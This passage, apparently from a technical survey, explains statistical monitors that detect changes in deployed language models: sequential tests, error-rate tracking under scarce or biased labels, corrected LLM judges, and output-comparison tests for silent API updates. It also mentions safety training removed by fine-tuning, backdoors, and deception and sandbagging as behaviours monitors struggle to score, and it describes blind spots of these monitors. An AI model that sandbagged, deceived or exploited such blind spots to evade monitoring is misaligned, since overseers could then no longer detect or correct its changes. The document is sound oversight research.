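The network sets its bet before it receives the new scores. If the two models behave the same way, *φ*(*b*) and *φ*(*b*′) have the same average, so the bet can't make money on average. The tolerance *ε* makes the bet slightly unfavourable, so differences too small to matter don't cause an alarm. The regulator concludes that the behaviour has changed when the money reaches 1/*α*.

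To test the method, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered versions of each. With *ε* = 0, *α* = 5% and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models.

Choosing the tolerance, *ε*, is harder. Richter and colleagues trained five versions of Llama 3, each on a different set of tasks unrelated to toxicity, and the training made the answers more toxic on average. They set one tolerance equal to the difference that new sampling settings caused in the original model. At this and similarly low tolerances, the test detected all five altered models every time. For one of the five, the test still raised an alarm in 3 of 24 runs at two higher tolerances that should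 have allowed the change. This could be chance, or the estimate of the true difference between the models may have been slightly wrong.

A larger difference takes far fewer prompts to detect. In a translation test, Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a model trained for many languages. On a standard measure of translation quality, Llama 3 averaged 0.17 and Aya averaged 0.30. The test detected the difference in nearly all of the 32 runs after 100 prompts.

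A regulator who repeated the whole test would still accumulate false alarms. If each audit has a 5% risk of a false alarm, weekly audits could produce an average of up to 2.6 false alarms a year. At that rate, with an average of 0.86 real changes a year, only about a quarter of the alarms would be real. Each audit also needs answers from the approved model, so if the provider might withdraw that version, the regulator has to collect and store enough answers beforehand.

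Richter and colleagues add that the test isn't designed for changes that affect only a few prompts, such as a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase). The test also needs a reliable way to score the behaviour being monitored, which they consider an open problem for deception and for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

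## When only some answers can be checked

The detectors described so far need a label for every response. A fixed set of probes with an answer key provides these labels, but many tasks customers care about have no answer key. A company that uses a model to reply to its own customers might have time to check only one reply in a hundred. It might learn of a mistake only weeks later, or only if somebody complains. How well an error-rate monitor works in these conditions depends mostly on why labels are missing.

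### Labels missing at random

The easiest case is when a company checks a random sample of replies. Prati and de Faria (2026) point out in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* that the error rate among the checked replies is then unbiased. The only drawback is a smaller sample. The detection delay in requests is the delay in labels divided by the share of replies checked. In the running example, where the error rate rises from 10% to 15%, CUSUM needs about 310 labels to detect the change if its average run length is 10,000. That means 6,200 requests if staff check 5% of replies, and 31,000 if they check 1%.

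False alarms also become rarer per request, so a tester can shorten the run length to reduce the delay. If staff check 5% of replies, a run length of 10,000 labels is 200,000 requests. A tester who can accept a false alarm every 16,000 requests needs a run length of only 800 labels, and the delay falls to about 130 labels, or 2,600 requests.

Staff have to choose the replies they check at random, for example with a random number generator. If they check the first replies each morning, or the shortest ones, they may miss a change that affects the others.

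### Labels that arrive late

If every label takes equally long to arrive, the wait adds to the detection delay. At one probe an hour, CUSUM's 310 probes take 13 days, so if each label takes another 30 days, the alarm comes 43 days after the change. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait the blind period and simulates blind periods of 30 to 180 days for payment fraud.

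*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) compared four waiting times on artificial data modelled on a survey about mental health in the technology industry. A classifier predicted who would seek treatment, and the simulation gradually weakened the link between one survey answer and the outcome. Each step had 500 new cases, which arrived at 300 a day. The monitor used a simple threshold rather than DDM or ADWIN, and raised an alarm when precision, the share of positive predictions that were correct, fell more than five points below its starting value.

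| Labels arrive | Wait, in steps | First alarm in the simulation | Day of the first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0 | Step 6 | 10 |
| After a week | 4 | Step 10 | 17 |
| After a month | 18 | None by step 20 | 40, if the simulation had continued |
| After a year | 219 | None by step 20 | 375, if the simulation had continued |

Lafrance and colleagues report no alarm within the simulation's 20 steps when labels arrive a month or a year late, but those steps cover only about 33 days. A longer simulation would still have raised the alarm from step 6, but on the later dates in the table.

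Some sequential tests work with labels that arrive late. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas calculate a lower confidence bound on the average error rate since monitoring began. Their test raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the baseline rate plus a chosen tolerance. The test can use labels that arrive in delayed batches, but it still has to wait for them.

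The problem is more serious if wrong answers take longer to confirm than right ones. Suppose users confirm a right answer after 5 days but discover a mistake only after 60. With steady traffic and an error rate of 10%, 10% of each day's new labels are still errors. If the model's error rate then rises to 15%, the number of confirmed right answers falls after 5 days, but the extra errors don't show up until day 60. From day 5 to day 60, the error rate among new labels is only 10.5%. A change in traffic can also distort the monitored error rate. If the number of requests doubles within 55 days while the model stays the same, the error rate among new labels temporarily falls to about 5%.

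Prati and de Faria produced this kind of bias in a simulation where positive cases took 60 steps to confirm and negative ones took 5. Based on the labels that had arrived, the classifier appeared to find 86% of the positive cases, but the true figure was 71%. A tester can avoid the bias by grouping labels by request date and waiting until every label for that date has arrived, but this delays every alarm until the slowest labels are in.

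### Answers that users choose to report

Suppose users can flag answers they think are wrong, and staff check every flagged answer and no others. Before an update, users flag 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. The new model makes more errors, but they are more plausible, so users flag only 15% of them.

| Per 10,000 requests | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 1,000 | 1,500 |
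| Wrong answers that users flag | 300 | 225 |
| Right answers that users flag | 450 | 425 |
| Error rate among checked answers | 40% | 35% |
| Error rate among unchecked answers | 7.6% | 13.6% |

The model has become worse, but the monitor shows an improvement. DDM would raise no alarm, because it detects only increases in the error rate. ADWIN would eventually raise one. With 20,000 checked answers from before the update, it would need about 1,900 more, which would take about 29,000 requests. The tester would then record that the model had improved.

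If users flag a share *r*₁ of wrong answers and *r*₀ of right ones, the error rate *q* among checked answers satisfies

*q* / (1 − *q*) = (*r*₁/*r*₀) × *p* / (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the true error rate. The monitor therefore can't separate a change in the model's accuracy from a change in what users flag. Had users gone on flagging 30% of wrong answers, the observed rate would have risen from 40% to 51%, which exaggerates the change but has the right direction. In this example, the monitor shows an improvement whenever users flag less than about 19% of the new model's errors. It can also raise a false alarm. If a redesigned feedback button halves the number of right answers that users flag, the observed rate jumps from 40% to 57% with no change in the model.

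*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) notes that users often rate only a few percent of a language model's answers, and that dissatisfied users are more likely to do so. It proposes sorting conversations by topic, estimating quality within each topic, and weighting the topics by their share of all traffic. This removes the bias that arises when users give feedback more often on some topics than others. But it assumes that, within a topic, whether a user gives feedback does not depend on whether the answer was good. In the example above, users flag wrong answers more often than right ones on every topic, so sorting by topic would not reduce the bias.

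### Random audits and weighting

The simplest remedy is to check a small random sample of all answers, flagged or not. A company with 1,000 requests a day could check 20 of them daily and collect the 310 labels CUSUM needs in about 16 days. This assumes only that the sample is random and the checks are correct.

The tester can also keep the information users provide by checking every flagged answer and a random 2% of the rest. With inverse-probability weighting, the tester then weights each checked answer by one divided by its chance of being checked, so a flagged answer counts once and an unflagged one counts 50 times. After the update, 10,000 requests would yield 225 flagged errors and, on average, 25.5 errors among the 187 other answers checked. The weighted total is 225 + 25.5 × 50 = 1,500, which equals the actual number of errors.

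This works because the tester set the checking probabilities. It fails if the tester has to estimate them from users' past behaviour and that behaviour changes. Suppose the company checks only flagged answers and weights them using the old rates of 30% and 5%. Before the update, the weighted error rate matches the true rate of 10%. Afterwards, it is about 8%, although the true rate has risen to 15%.

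Prati and de Faria measured the benefit and danger of weighting in 200 simulated streams. The simulated system always learned the truth about the cases a classifier approved but checked only 10% of those it rejected. Estimates from the checked cases alone put the share of positive cases that the classifier found 43 points too low on average. Weighting by the true probabilities of a check reduced the bias to 3 points, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 14 points. In another set of streams, the chance of a check also depended on the true label, and weights that ignored this made the estimate 23 points too high.

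The variation comes from a few labels with large weights, and it gets worse if the monitor uses only recent data. On a real stream of card payments, a version that gradually discounted old cases had fewer than two frauds in its effective memory, and the weighted estimate was unreliable. DDM also can't use weighted labels directly, because its formula for the standard deviation assumes every value is zero or one.

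Prati and de Faria's own method fills in each missing label with the classifier's estimated probabilities, after adjusting them to match the cases checked so far. It assumes that the adjusted probabilities are also right for the unchecked cases. In the first set of simulations, its estimates had a bias of about 1 point and a standard deviation of only 2.5. On the card payments, with late labels as well as missing ones, the estimate was 14 points too low.

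### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

A language-model judge can label every answer, but it makes mistakes of its own. If it marks a share *a* of right answers wrong and misses a share *b* of errors, the observed error rate is *q* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*, as derived earlier. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model judges. The tester estimates *a* and *b* from answers that people have also labelled. Such a set usually contains few errors. With 100 answers and a 10% error rate, the estimate of *b* is based on about ten errors and has a standard error of more than nine percentage points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a way to allocate the human labels that narrows the final confidence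 interval.

A more serious weakness of the correction for a monitor is that the judge's error rates depend on the model it is judging, even if the judge itself stays the same. Suppose the judge marks 2% of right answers wrong and misses 10% of the old model's errors, but misses 40% of the new model's more plausible ones. If the true error rate rises from 10% to 15%, the share of answers the judge marks wrong goes from 10.8% to 10.7%. No detector could find the change in that stream, and the correction with the old values of *a* and *b* puts the new model's error rate at 9.9%. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), a tester can reuse these values for another model only if the judge's error rates are the same for both, and a silent update can break that condition.

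Judges can be systematically wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), language models resolved 9% to 32% more cases when they could use feedback from users. But a judge that compared the answers in pairs often preferred those written without the feedback. The judge was often wrong about the cases that the model had been unable to fix on its own, so a judge may be least reliable on the questions a model finds hardest.

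Prediction-powered inference avoids the need for fixed values of *a* and *b* by collecting new human labels throughout. The estimated error rate is

the average judge label on all answers + the average of (human label − judge label) on a random sample.

In the example, the judge's average after the update is 10.7%. The human labels are higher than the judge's by 4.3 points on average, so the estimate is 15%. This estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. A good judge reduces the number of human labels needed, because the difference between the two labels varies less than the human label does. With plenty of judge labels, matching the precision of human labels alone takes about a third as many human labels before the update and about 60% as many after it, when the judge is less accurate.

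Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add this estimate to Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. They prove that the limit on false alarms holds for any judge. The proof requires at least one true label at every step, and the labelled cases must come from the same distribution as the rest, so users' complaints can't serve as the labelled cases.

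In Zhang and colleagues' main language-model experiment, a small Qwen model answered questions, with one true label and 15 judge labels per step. They gave it harder questions from step 200, and its average error rate since the start passed the permitted level at step 280. The test with true labels alone raised an alarm at about step 530, and the version with a judge at about step 500. When they added a rule that adjusted the judge's weight, the alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and at step 509 with the weakest judge.

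The savings are smaller than the threefold reduction in labels might suggest, partly because the test tracks the average since monitoring began. Old answers therefore dilute new errors, as in DDM. The default settings also allow a 25% risk of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

### Choosing which answers to label

A tester with few labels can also use them where a change seems most likely. Suppose a company's traffic has ten equally common topics, each with a 10% error rate, and an update raises the rate on one topic to 60%. The overall rate rises to 15%, and detecting that rise with random checks takes roughly 360 labels, as calculated earlier. If all the labels came from the affected topic, seven would be enough, with the same risks of error.

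The tester doesn't know in advance which topic that will be. Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, use part of each round of labels on inputs similar to those that had large errors in the past. The rest go to regions chosen at random, favoring those that have gone longest without a label. The monitor tracks two moving averages, one of the largest recent errors and one of how much the errors vary. In trials on artificial data and UK electricity prices, the method found local changes with fewer labels than the methods it was compared with.

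The method assumes that errors cluster among similar inputs and that earlier errors indicate where to look. The random part can catch a change on a topic with no earlier errors, but it may take many rounds to reach that topic. Pyeon and colleagues designed the method for models that predict numbers, where similarity between inputs is easy to measure. For written prompts, a tester could instead treat prompts on the same topic as similar.

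Labels chosen this way can cause false alarms if the tester feeds them straight into DDM or ADWIN. Suppose one topic in ten has an error rate of 28% and the others have 8%, for an overall rate of 10%. If the tester starts taking half of the labels from the difficult topic and the rest at random from all topics, the measured error rate rises to 19%, although the model hasn't changed. The tester can avoid this by running a separate detector for each topic or by weighting each label by the inverse of its probability of selection.

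### Monitoring with no new labels

Some methods try to detect a rise in errors without any labels after monitoring begins. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict how large the first model's error will be on each input. They use old labelled data to choose a cutoff that separates large errors from small ones. The monitor tracks the share of new inputs whose predicted error is above the cutoff. It raises an alarm when that share exceeds the old rate of large errors by more than a tolerance plus a margin for chance.

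The second model doesn't have to be very accurate. In tests on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health data, it never explained more than 30% of the variation in errors. It still flagged between 40% and 90% of the large errors, and usually less than a quarter of its flags were wrong.

Amoukou and colleagues' limit on false alarms assumes that the share of inputs that are flagged despite having a small error doesn't rise above its old level. They find that realistic data violate this assumption only slightly. Even when the assumption holds, the monitor can miss a real decline if the second model flags fewer of the new errors.

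The method has a more basic problem with silent updates behind an API, because the second model examines only the input. If the questions come from a fixed pool, it flags the same share of them before and after the update, whatever the new model answers. A tester could train it to examine the response as well, but it would then be another judge with the same weaknesses. Suppose this judge flags 60% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. When the error rate rises from 10% to 15%, the flagged share rises from 7.8% to 10.7%. The alarm level is the old error rate of 10% plus the tolerance and the margin, so the monitor would take a very long time to raise an alarm, if it ever did.

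Another approach estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence. If a model is right on 80% of the answers it assigns a probability of 80%, and likewise at other levels, its average confidence equals its accuracy. Solozobov explains that this match usually no longer holds when the relation between questions and correct answers changes, and that the method then tends to overestimate accuracy. An update to an API model could also change how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

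In a second study, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) tested the limits of label-free monitoring on 1.37 million loans. The study changed which loans counted as defaults without changing the applications. Four measures based on the applications and the model's scores did not change, which was certain in advance because none of them uses the outcomes. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that, when the model is fixed, a monitor without labels can detect only changes that affect the inputs.

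An update to an API model changes its responses, and a tester can compare the old and new responses without any labels. But the tester can't tell from this comparison alone whether the error rate has gone up or down. When two models answer the same question differently, either could be the better one, unless the tester has a label or an assumption about which answers tend to be right.

In the example with flagged answers, staff have confirmed 225 errors in the 10,000 requests since the update, and nobody has checked 9,350 of the answers. The reports alone are therefore consistent with any error rate from 2.25%, if all the unchecked answers are right, to 95.75%, if they are all wrong.

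An assumption about users can narrow the range. If the tester assumes that users still flag exactly 5% of right answers, the 425 flagged right answers imply 8,500 right answers and an error rate of 15%. But if users now flag 4.7% of right answers, the same 425 reports imply an error rate of about 10%, and the model may not have become worse. A random check of 100 answers that found 15 errors would give a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 24%, without any assumption about what users flag.

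## Comparing outputs directly when no answers can be graded

When answers can't be graded, a tester can still check whether an endpoint's answers come from the same distribution as before. The tester sends the same prompts at two times and compares the two sets of responses. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes this as a two-sample problem. The null hypothesis is that *P*, the distribution of the earlier responses, equals *Q*, the distribution of the later ones, for every prompt in the test. The earlier responses usually come from the endpoint itself, but for an open-weight model they can come from a copy that the tester runs.

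Such a test needs no answer key, judge or user reports, and it can detect changes that leave the error rate the same.

### Why identical requests get different answers

At normal settings, a model draws its tokens at random, so the simplest test, checking whether an endpoint still gives exactly the same answer, doesn't work. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the model should always choose the most probable token and give the same answer every time.

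In practice the answers still vary because of rounding. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ comes to 0 if the computer starts with the first two numbers and 0.1 if it starts with the last two. A chip that runs a language model computes very long sums, and it may split them up differently depending on how many requests it is processing at once. The same request can therefore get slightly different probabilities on a busy server than on a quiet one. If the two most probable tokens have almost equal probabilities, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then differs too.

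According to *The Unseen Variable*, the lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. When the lab used software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical. That software is slower, which gives providers a reason not to use it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for its own version, compared with 61.5% for the lab's.

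A test therefore has to compare the difference between two sets of responses with the variation that occurs anyway. One way is a permutation test, in which the tester pools the two sets, splits them at random into two new sets, and measures the difference between those. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of random splits that give a difference at least as large as the original one. Both sets should cover the same conditions, because server load alone could make responses from a quiet night differ from those from a busy afternoon. It's safer to spread each set over a whole day.

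### Comparing whole texts

Gao and colleagues measure the difference between two sets of responses with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average similarity of two old responses + average similarity of two new responses − 2 × average similarity of an old and a new response.

They compare only responses to the same prompt, and measure similarity by the number of positions at which two responses have the same token. Suppose a prompt asks for a one-word answer, and the old model outputs "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise, while the new model outputs each half the time. Two old answers match 82% of the time, two new answers match 50% of the time, and an old and a new answer match 50% of the time. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32. If the model hadn't changed, it would be zero, apart from chance. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same idea to an AI agent's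 choice of tools.

In Gao and colleagues' main trials, the model continued 25 Wikipedia extracts for up to 50 tokens each. With ten responses per prompt and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of quantization and watermarking (small changes in word choice that let a provider recognise its own text). It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per test. Eleven endpoints gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights at both 16-bit and 32-bit precision. The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were.

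Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, reduce each text to a few numbers, such as its word count or a score for how positive it sounds. They compare one of these features at a time with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible value, the test calculates the share of old texts and the share of new texts at or below it, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. With *n* texts in each set, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about

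1.36 × √(2/*n*).

A model may change while the tester is still collecting texts, so Dima and colleagues also compared mixtures of texts from two old OpenAI models. With 11,000 texts in each collection, comparing word counts detected a difference of three percentage points in the mixing proportions 97% of the time. With 22,000 texts, it detected a difference of two points 84% of the time.

Most updates will probably be harder to detect than the changes tested here. The newer model's texts averaged 284 tokens and the older model's 107, so word count was unusually informative. The collections in each pair also seem to have shared most of their texts. With many features, the test found no differences at all, whereas independent texts should have produced false alarms in about 5% of comparisons. Fresh texts would vary more. However, detecting a complete switch between two models this different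 would probably take only a few dozen texts.

Dima and colleagues also had Llama 3 70B write book reviews, and added a line to its system prompt saying that it was the saddest language model ever, along with an instruction to ignore that line. Individual reviews looked normal, but the average sentiment score across 3,000 reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.42, and the test easily detected the change. A line saying that it was the happiest model ever also lowered the score, to 0.48.

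Very short answers can be enough to tell current models apart. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to choose from short lists of options such as numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the test compares 50 answers to each of five prompts with 1,000 stored answers per prompt. For the four models whose costs they studied, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048. But it allows a 5% risk of a false alarm, so running it daily could produce about 18 false alarms a year. The trials also replaced one model with another, which is a much larger change than most updates.

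A tester with a trusted copy of the model can use a more detailed comparison, described in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. According to *DiFR* (2025), the test finds the rank of the API's token in the copy's probability distribution. If both are the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly. The test can't be used on most closed models, because the tester can't run a copy of them.

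### Log probabilities of a single token

A sampled token reveals little about its probability. Suppose a token's probability rises from 50% to 51%. Detecting this by counting how often the token appears would take about 21,000 responses, even if the old probability is known exactly. If the API returns log probabilities, the rise appears as an increase of 0.02. Three responses are then enough to detect it if random variation in the log probability has a standard deviation of 0.01.

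Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 method, log-probability tracking, sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. The tester repeats the request, for example ten times before and ten times after a suspected change, and averages each token's log probability. If āᵢ is the old average for token *i*, b̄ᵢ the new one and *k* the number of different tokens, the statistic is

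*S* = (1/*k*) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.

If a token is missing from one of the lists, the method gives it the lowest log probability on that list. A permutation test then turns *S* into a p-value.

One token can be enough because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter weights throughout the model, which affects the answer to almost any prompt. In trials with 16 prompts, the longest, at 33 tokens, did only slightly better than "x". The main limitation is access to log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, but only 23% of the endpoints returned log probabilities.

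### Prompts on which two tokens tie

The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues, called B3IT, needs only the text of the response. It uses prompts on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature *T*, if one token's log probability is higher than the other's by *d*, and no other token is likely, the model chooses the first one with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*d*/*T*)).

Suppose a small change to the model raises *d* by 0.01. The table gives the probability of the first token before and after the change, for one prompt where the tokens were tied and another where the first token led by 2.

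| Temperature | Tied prompt, before | Tied prompt, after | Prompt with a clear leader, before | Prompt with a clear leader, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.25% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 52.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% | 100% | 100% |

At a normal temperature, the change is almost invisible on either prompt. Close to temperature 0, it makes the model give the same answer to the tied prompt nearly every time, but has no visible effect on the other prompt. Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change falls to zero if one token leads. If two or more tokens tie for first place, the signal grows without limit, except for rare kinds of change.

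Real models have many perfect ties, though exact arithmetic would produce almost none. The paper attributes them to limited numerical precision and variation between identical requests. To find them, B3IT sends each short prompt three times at temperature 0 and keeps the prompts that get more than one answer. It found at least one such prompt on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how many prompts it tried and whether it included models that must reason before answering.

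B3IT then collects 50 reference answers to each of five tied prompts. Each later check takes only three answers per prompt. In the paper's experiments, B3IT averages the distance between the old and new shares of each token across the prompts. That average is about 0.25 if nothing has changed and 0.5 if every prompt now gives only one of its two old answers. The simplest rule, raising an alarm if one of the original tokens no longer appears, would produce too many false alarms. Two equally likely tokens give the same answer three times in a row 25% of the time, so with five unchanged prompts this rule would raise a false alarm in about 76% of checks.

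### The TinyChange benchmark

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange in 2025 to compare methods on small changes. They made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained some versions further on 1 to 512 real conversations. In others, they added random noise to the weights or removed some of the weights.

The table compares log-probability tracking with Gao and colleagues' test and with an accuracy monitor based on the 100 algebra questions described earlier. The AUC is the chance that comparing an altered model with the original gives a higher score than comparing the original with itself, so guessing would give 0.5. The costs are for a year of hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices.

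| Method | Requests per hour | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy monitor | 100 | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | 1 | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |

This is the closest available evidence on how well an error-rate monitor detects changes in a language model. The accuracy monitor did almost as well overall as log-probability tracking, and their intervals overlap, but it cost more than 2,000 times as much. It was also less sensitive to the smallest changes. About 6% of the weights had to be removed before it reliably detected the change, whereas log-probability tracking detected the removal of only 0.1%.

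The accuracy monitor had an advantage over DDM and ADWIN because it compared accuracy question by question. A monitor that tracked a single error stream would probably have detected fewer of the changes.

The accuracy monitor is expensive mainly because it sends 100 probes every hour. At these prices, one algebra probe costs about 0.04 cents, so sending one an hour would cost $3.32 a year. In the running example, where the error rate rises from 10% to 15%, CUSUM's 310 probes would cost about 12 cents.

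The 2026 paper repeated the comparison with nine models and a wider range of changes, including much smaller ones. B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year, close to log-probability tracking. At a similar cost, the next-best text-only method, Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, reached 0.61. Reaching 0.88 with it cost $67 a year.

In this comparison, the accuracy monitor did worse than Model Equality Testing on fine-tuned models, reversing the earlier ranking. Possible reasons are the smaller changes and the use of temperature 0 and shorter responses for Model Equality Testing. The accuracy monitor's AUC of 0.878 therefore applies only to one set of changes and questions.

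### Changes found on live endpoints

For more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints run by ten providers. They compared each run of 24 responses with the 24 before it and counted a change only if the statistic *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

| Provider | Changes per endpoint per year | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years of monitoring | Endpoints |
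|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Total | 0.86 | 37 | 42.8 | 189 |

OpenAI's lack of suspected changes is unlikely to be luck. At the average rate, its endpoints would have had about six, and the chance of having none would be about 0.3%. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Two of them occurred on free endpoints whose paid versions also changed, so the number of separate updates was probably slightly below 37.

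The earlier estimates of how many alarms would be real used the total rate of 0.86, but these changes are only suspected. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The rate also leaves out small changes. An *S* of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the rule would miss many of the subtle changes that the same method detected in TinyChange. The true number of changes could therefore be much higher.

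B3IT's field trial found changes more often. It checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and counted a change if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days, then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints changed, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. With so few changes, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 5. The trial also covered different endpoints and used a different rule, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

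Public records confirm one of the eight. According to Together AI's changelog, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one on 29 January 2026. B3IT correctly detected this switch, although it was public rather than silent. Two other endpoints that served an older DeepSeek model may have made a switch that Together AI had announced for the same model on 23 January.

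### Differences that do no harm

These tests can detect tiny changes, but they don't show whether a change makes the answers worse. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from December 2025 in which a monitoring system flagged a change in a model served by the provider Parasail. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched to another hardware provider. The answers had changed, but the alarm didn't show whether they were less accurate.

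Gao and colleagues measured how closely the size of the difference between outputs matched the change in accuracy on a set of programming problems. The correlation was moderate, and differences in MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. Two versions of a Llama model were far apart although both solved fewer than 10% of the problems, with one writing incorrect code and the other writing nonsense.

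Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change, because even switching to a new chip can make research harder to reproduce. Researchers and auditors have good reason to care about such changes, but a company that only needs its product to keep working could spend a lot of time investigating alarms about changes that don't affect the product.

Comparing only the first token of replies to the prompt "x" can also miss harmful changes. If a provider shortens answers by making the model more likely to stop, the first token may not change. The letter "x" might not trigger a new safety filter. If an endpoint chooses between several models, it might always send such a simple prompt to the same one, and the test would then miss changes to the others.

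The tester can reduce this problem by choosing what counts as similar. Gao and colleagues point out that if their test compares only whether responses pass an automatic check, it becomes a test of accuracy. Such a test ignores harmless changes in wording, but it requires a way to check answers and can miss changes that leave accuracy the same.

### Passing the comparison to ADWIN or CUSUM

All of these tests compare two sets of responses. A monitor that repeats the tests accumulates false alarms, just as it would with a repeated accuracy test. The tester can control this by passing the results to a sequential detector.

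B3IT's tied prompts fit ADWIN especially well, because each one can produce a stream of ones and zeros. The tester records 1 if the answer is the token that was more common in the reference set and 0 otherwise. Before a change, the average is about 0.5. If a change breaks the tie, the average of the new answers goes to 0 or 1. With 1,000 answers from before the change and *δ* = 0.002, ADWIN would raise an alarm after about 40 new ones. In the running example, after 1,000 stable probes, it would never detect the rise in errors on the expected path. The tester should leave time between requests, because server load affects which token appears and could make answers close together in time agree.

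Log-probability tracking gives a number that can be larger than 1, so it suits CUSUM better. The paper suggests CUSUM as a possible improvement but doesn't test it. A tester could compare each day's responses with a fixed baseline and convert the result to *z*, the number of standard deviations by which *S* exceeds its normal average. The score is then

*C*ₙ = max(*C*ₙ₋₁, 0) + *z*ₙ − 0.5.

If the daily values are independent and roughly normal, an alarm threshold of about 5 gives an average run length of 1,000 days between false alarms. A lasting rise of one standard deviation would cause an alarm after about 10 days, and a rise of 12 standard deviations would cause one the next day. The rise lasts only if the baseline is fixed. The live survey compared each day with the day before, so two days after a change both sets of outputs come from the new model and the difference disappears.

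Leshin and colleagues published the closest example of this combination. Their Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests every few hours, converts the responses to vectors and compares them with a baseline. A permutation test gives a p-value for each comparison. The monitor combines these p-values using e-values, which work like the bets described earlier. For example, when nothing has changed, *p* should be uniformly distributed, so a bet that pays 1/(2√*p*) pays one on average. Two p-values of 0.01 would each pay 5, and together they would turn one dollar into 25. When the evidence reaches a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and makes the latest responses the new baseline.

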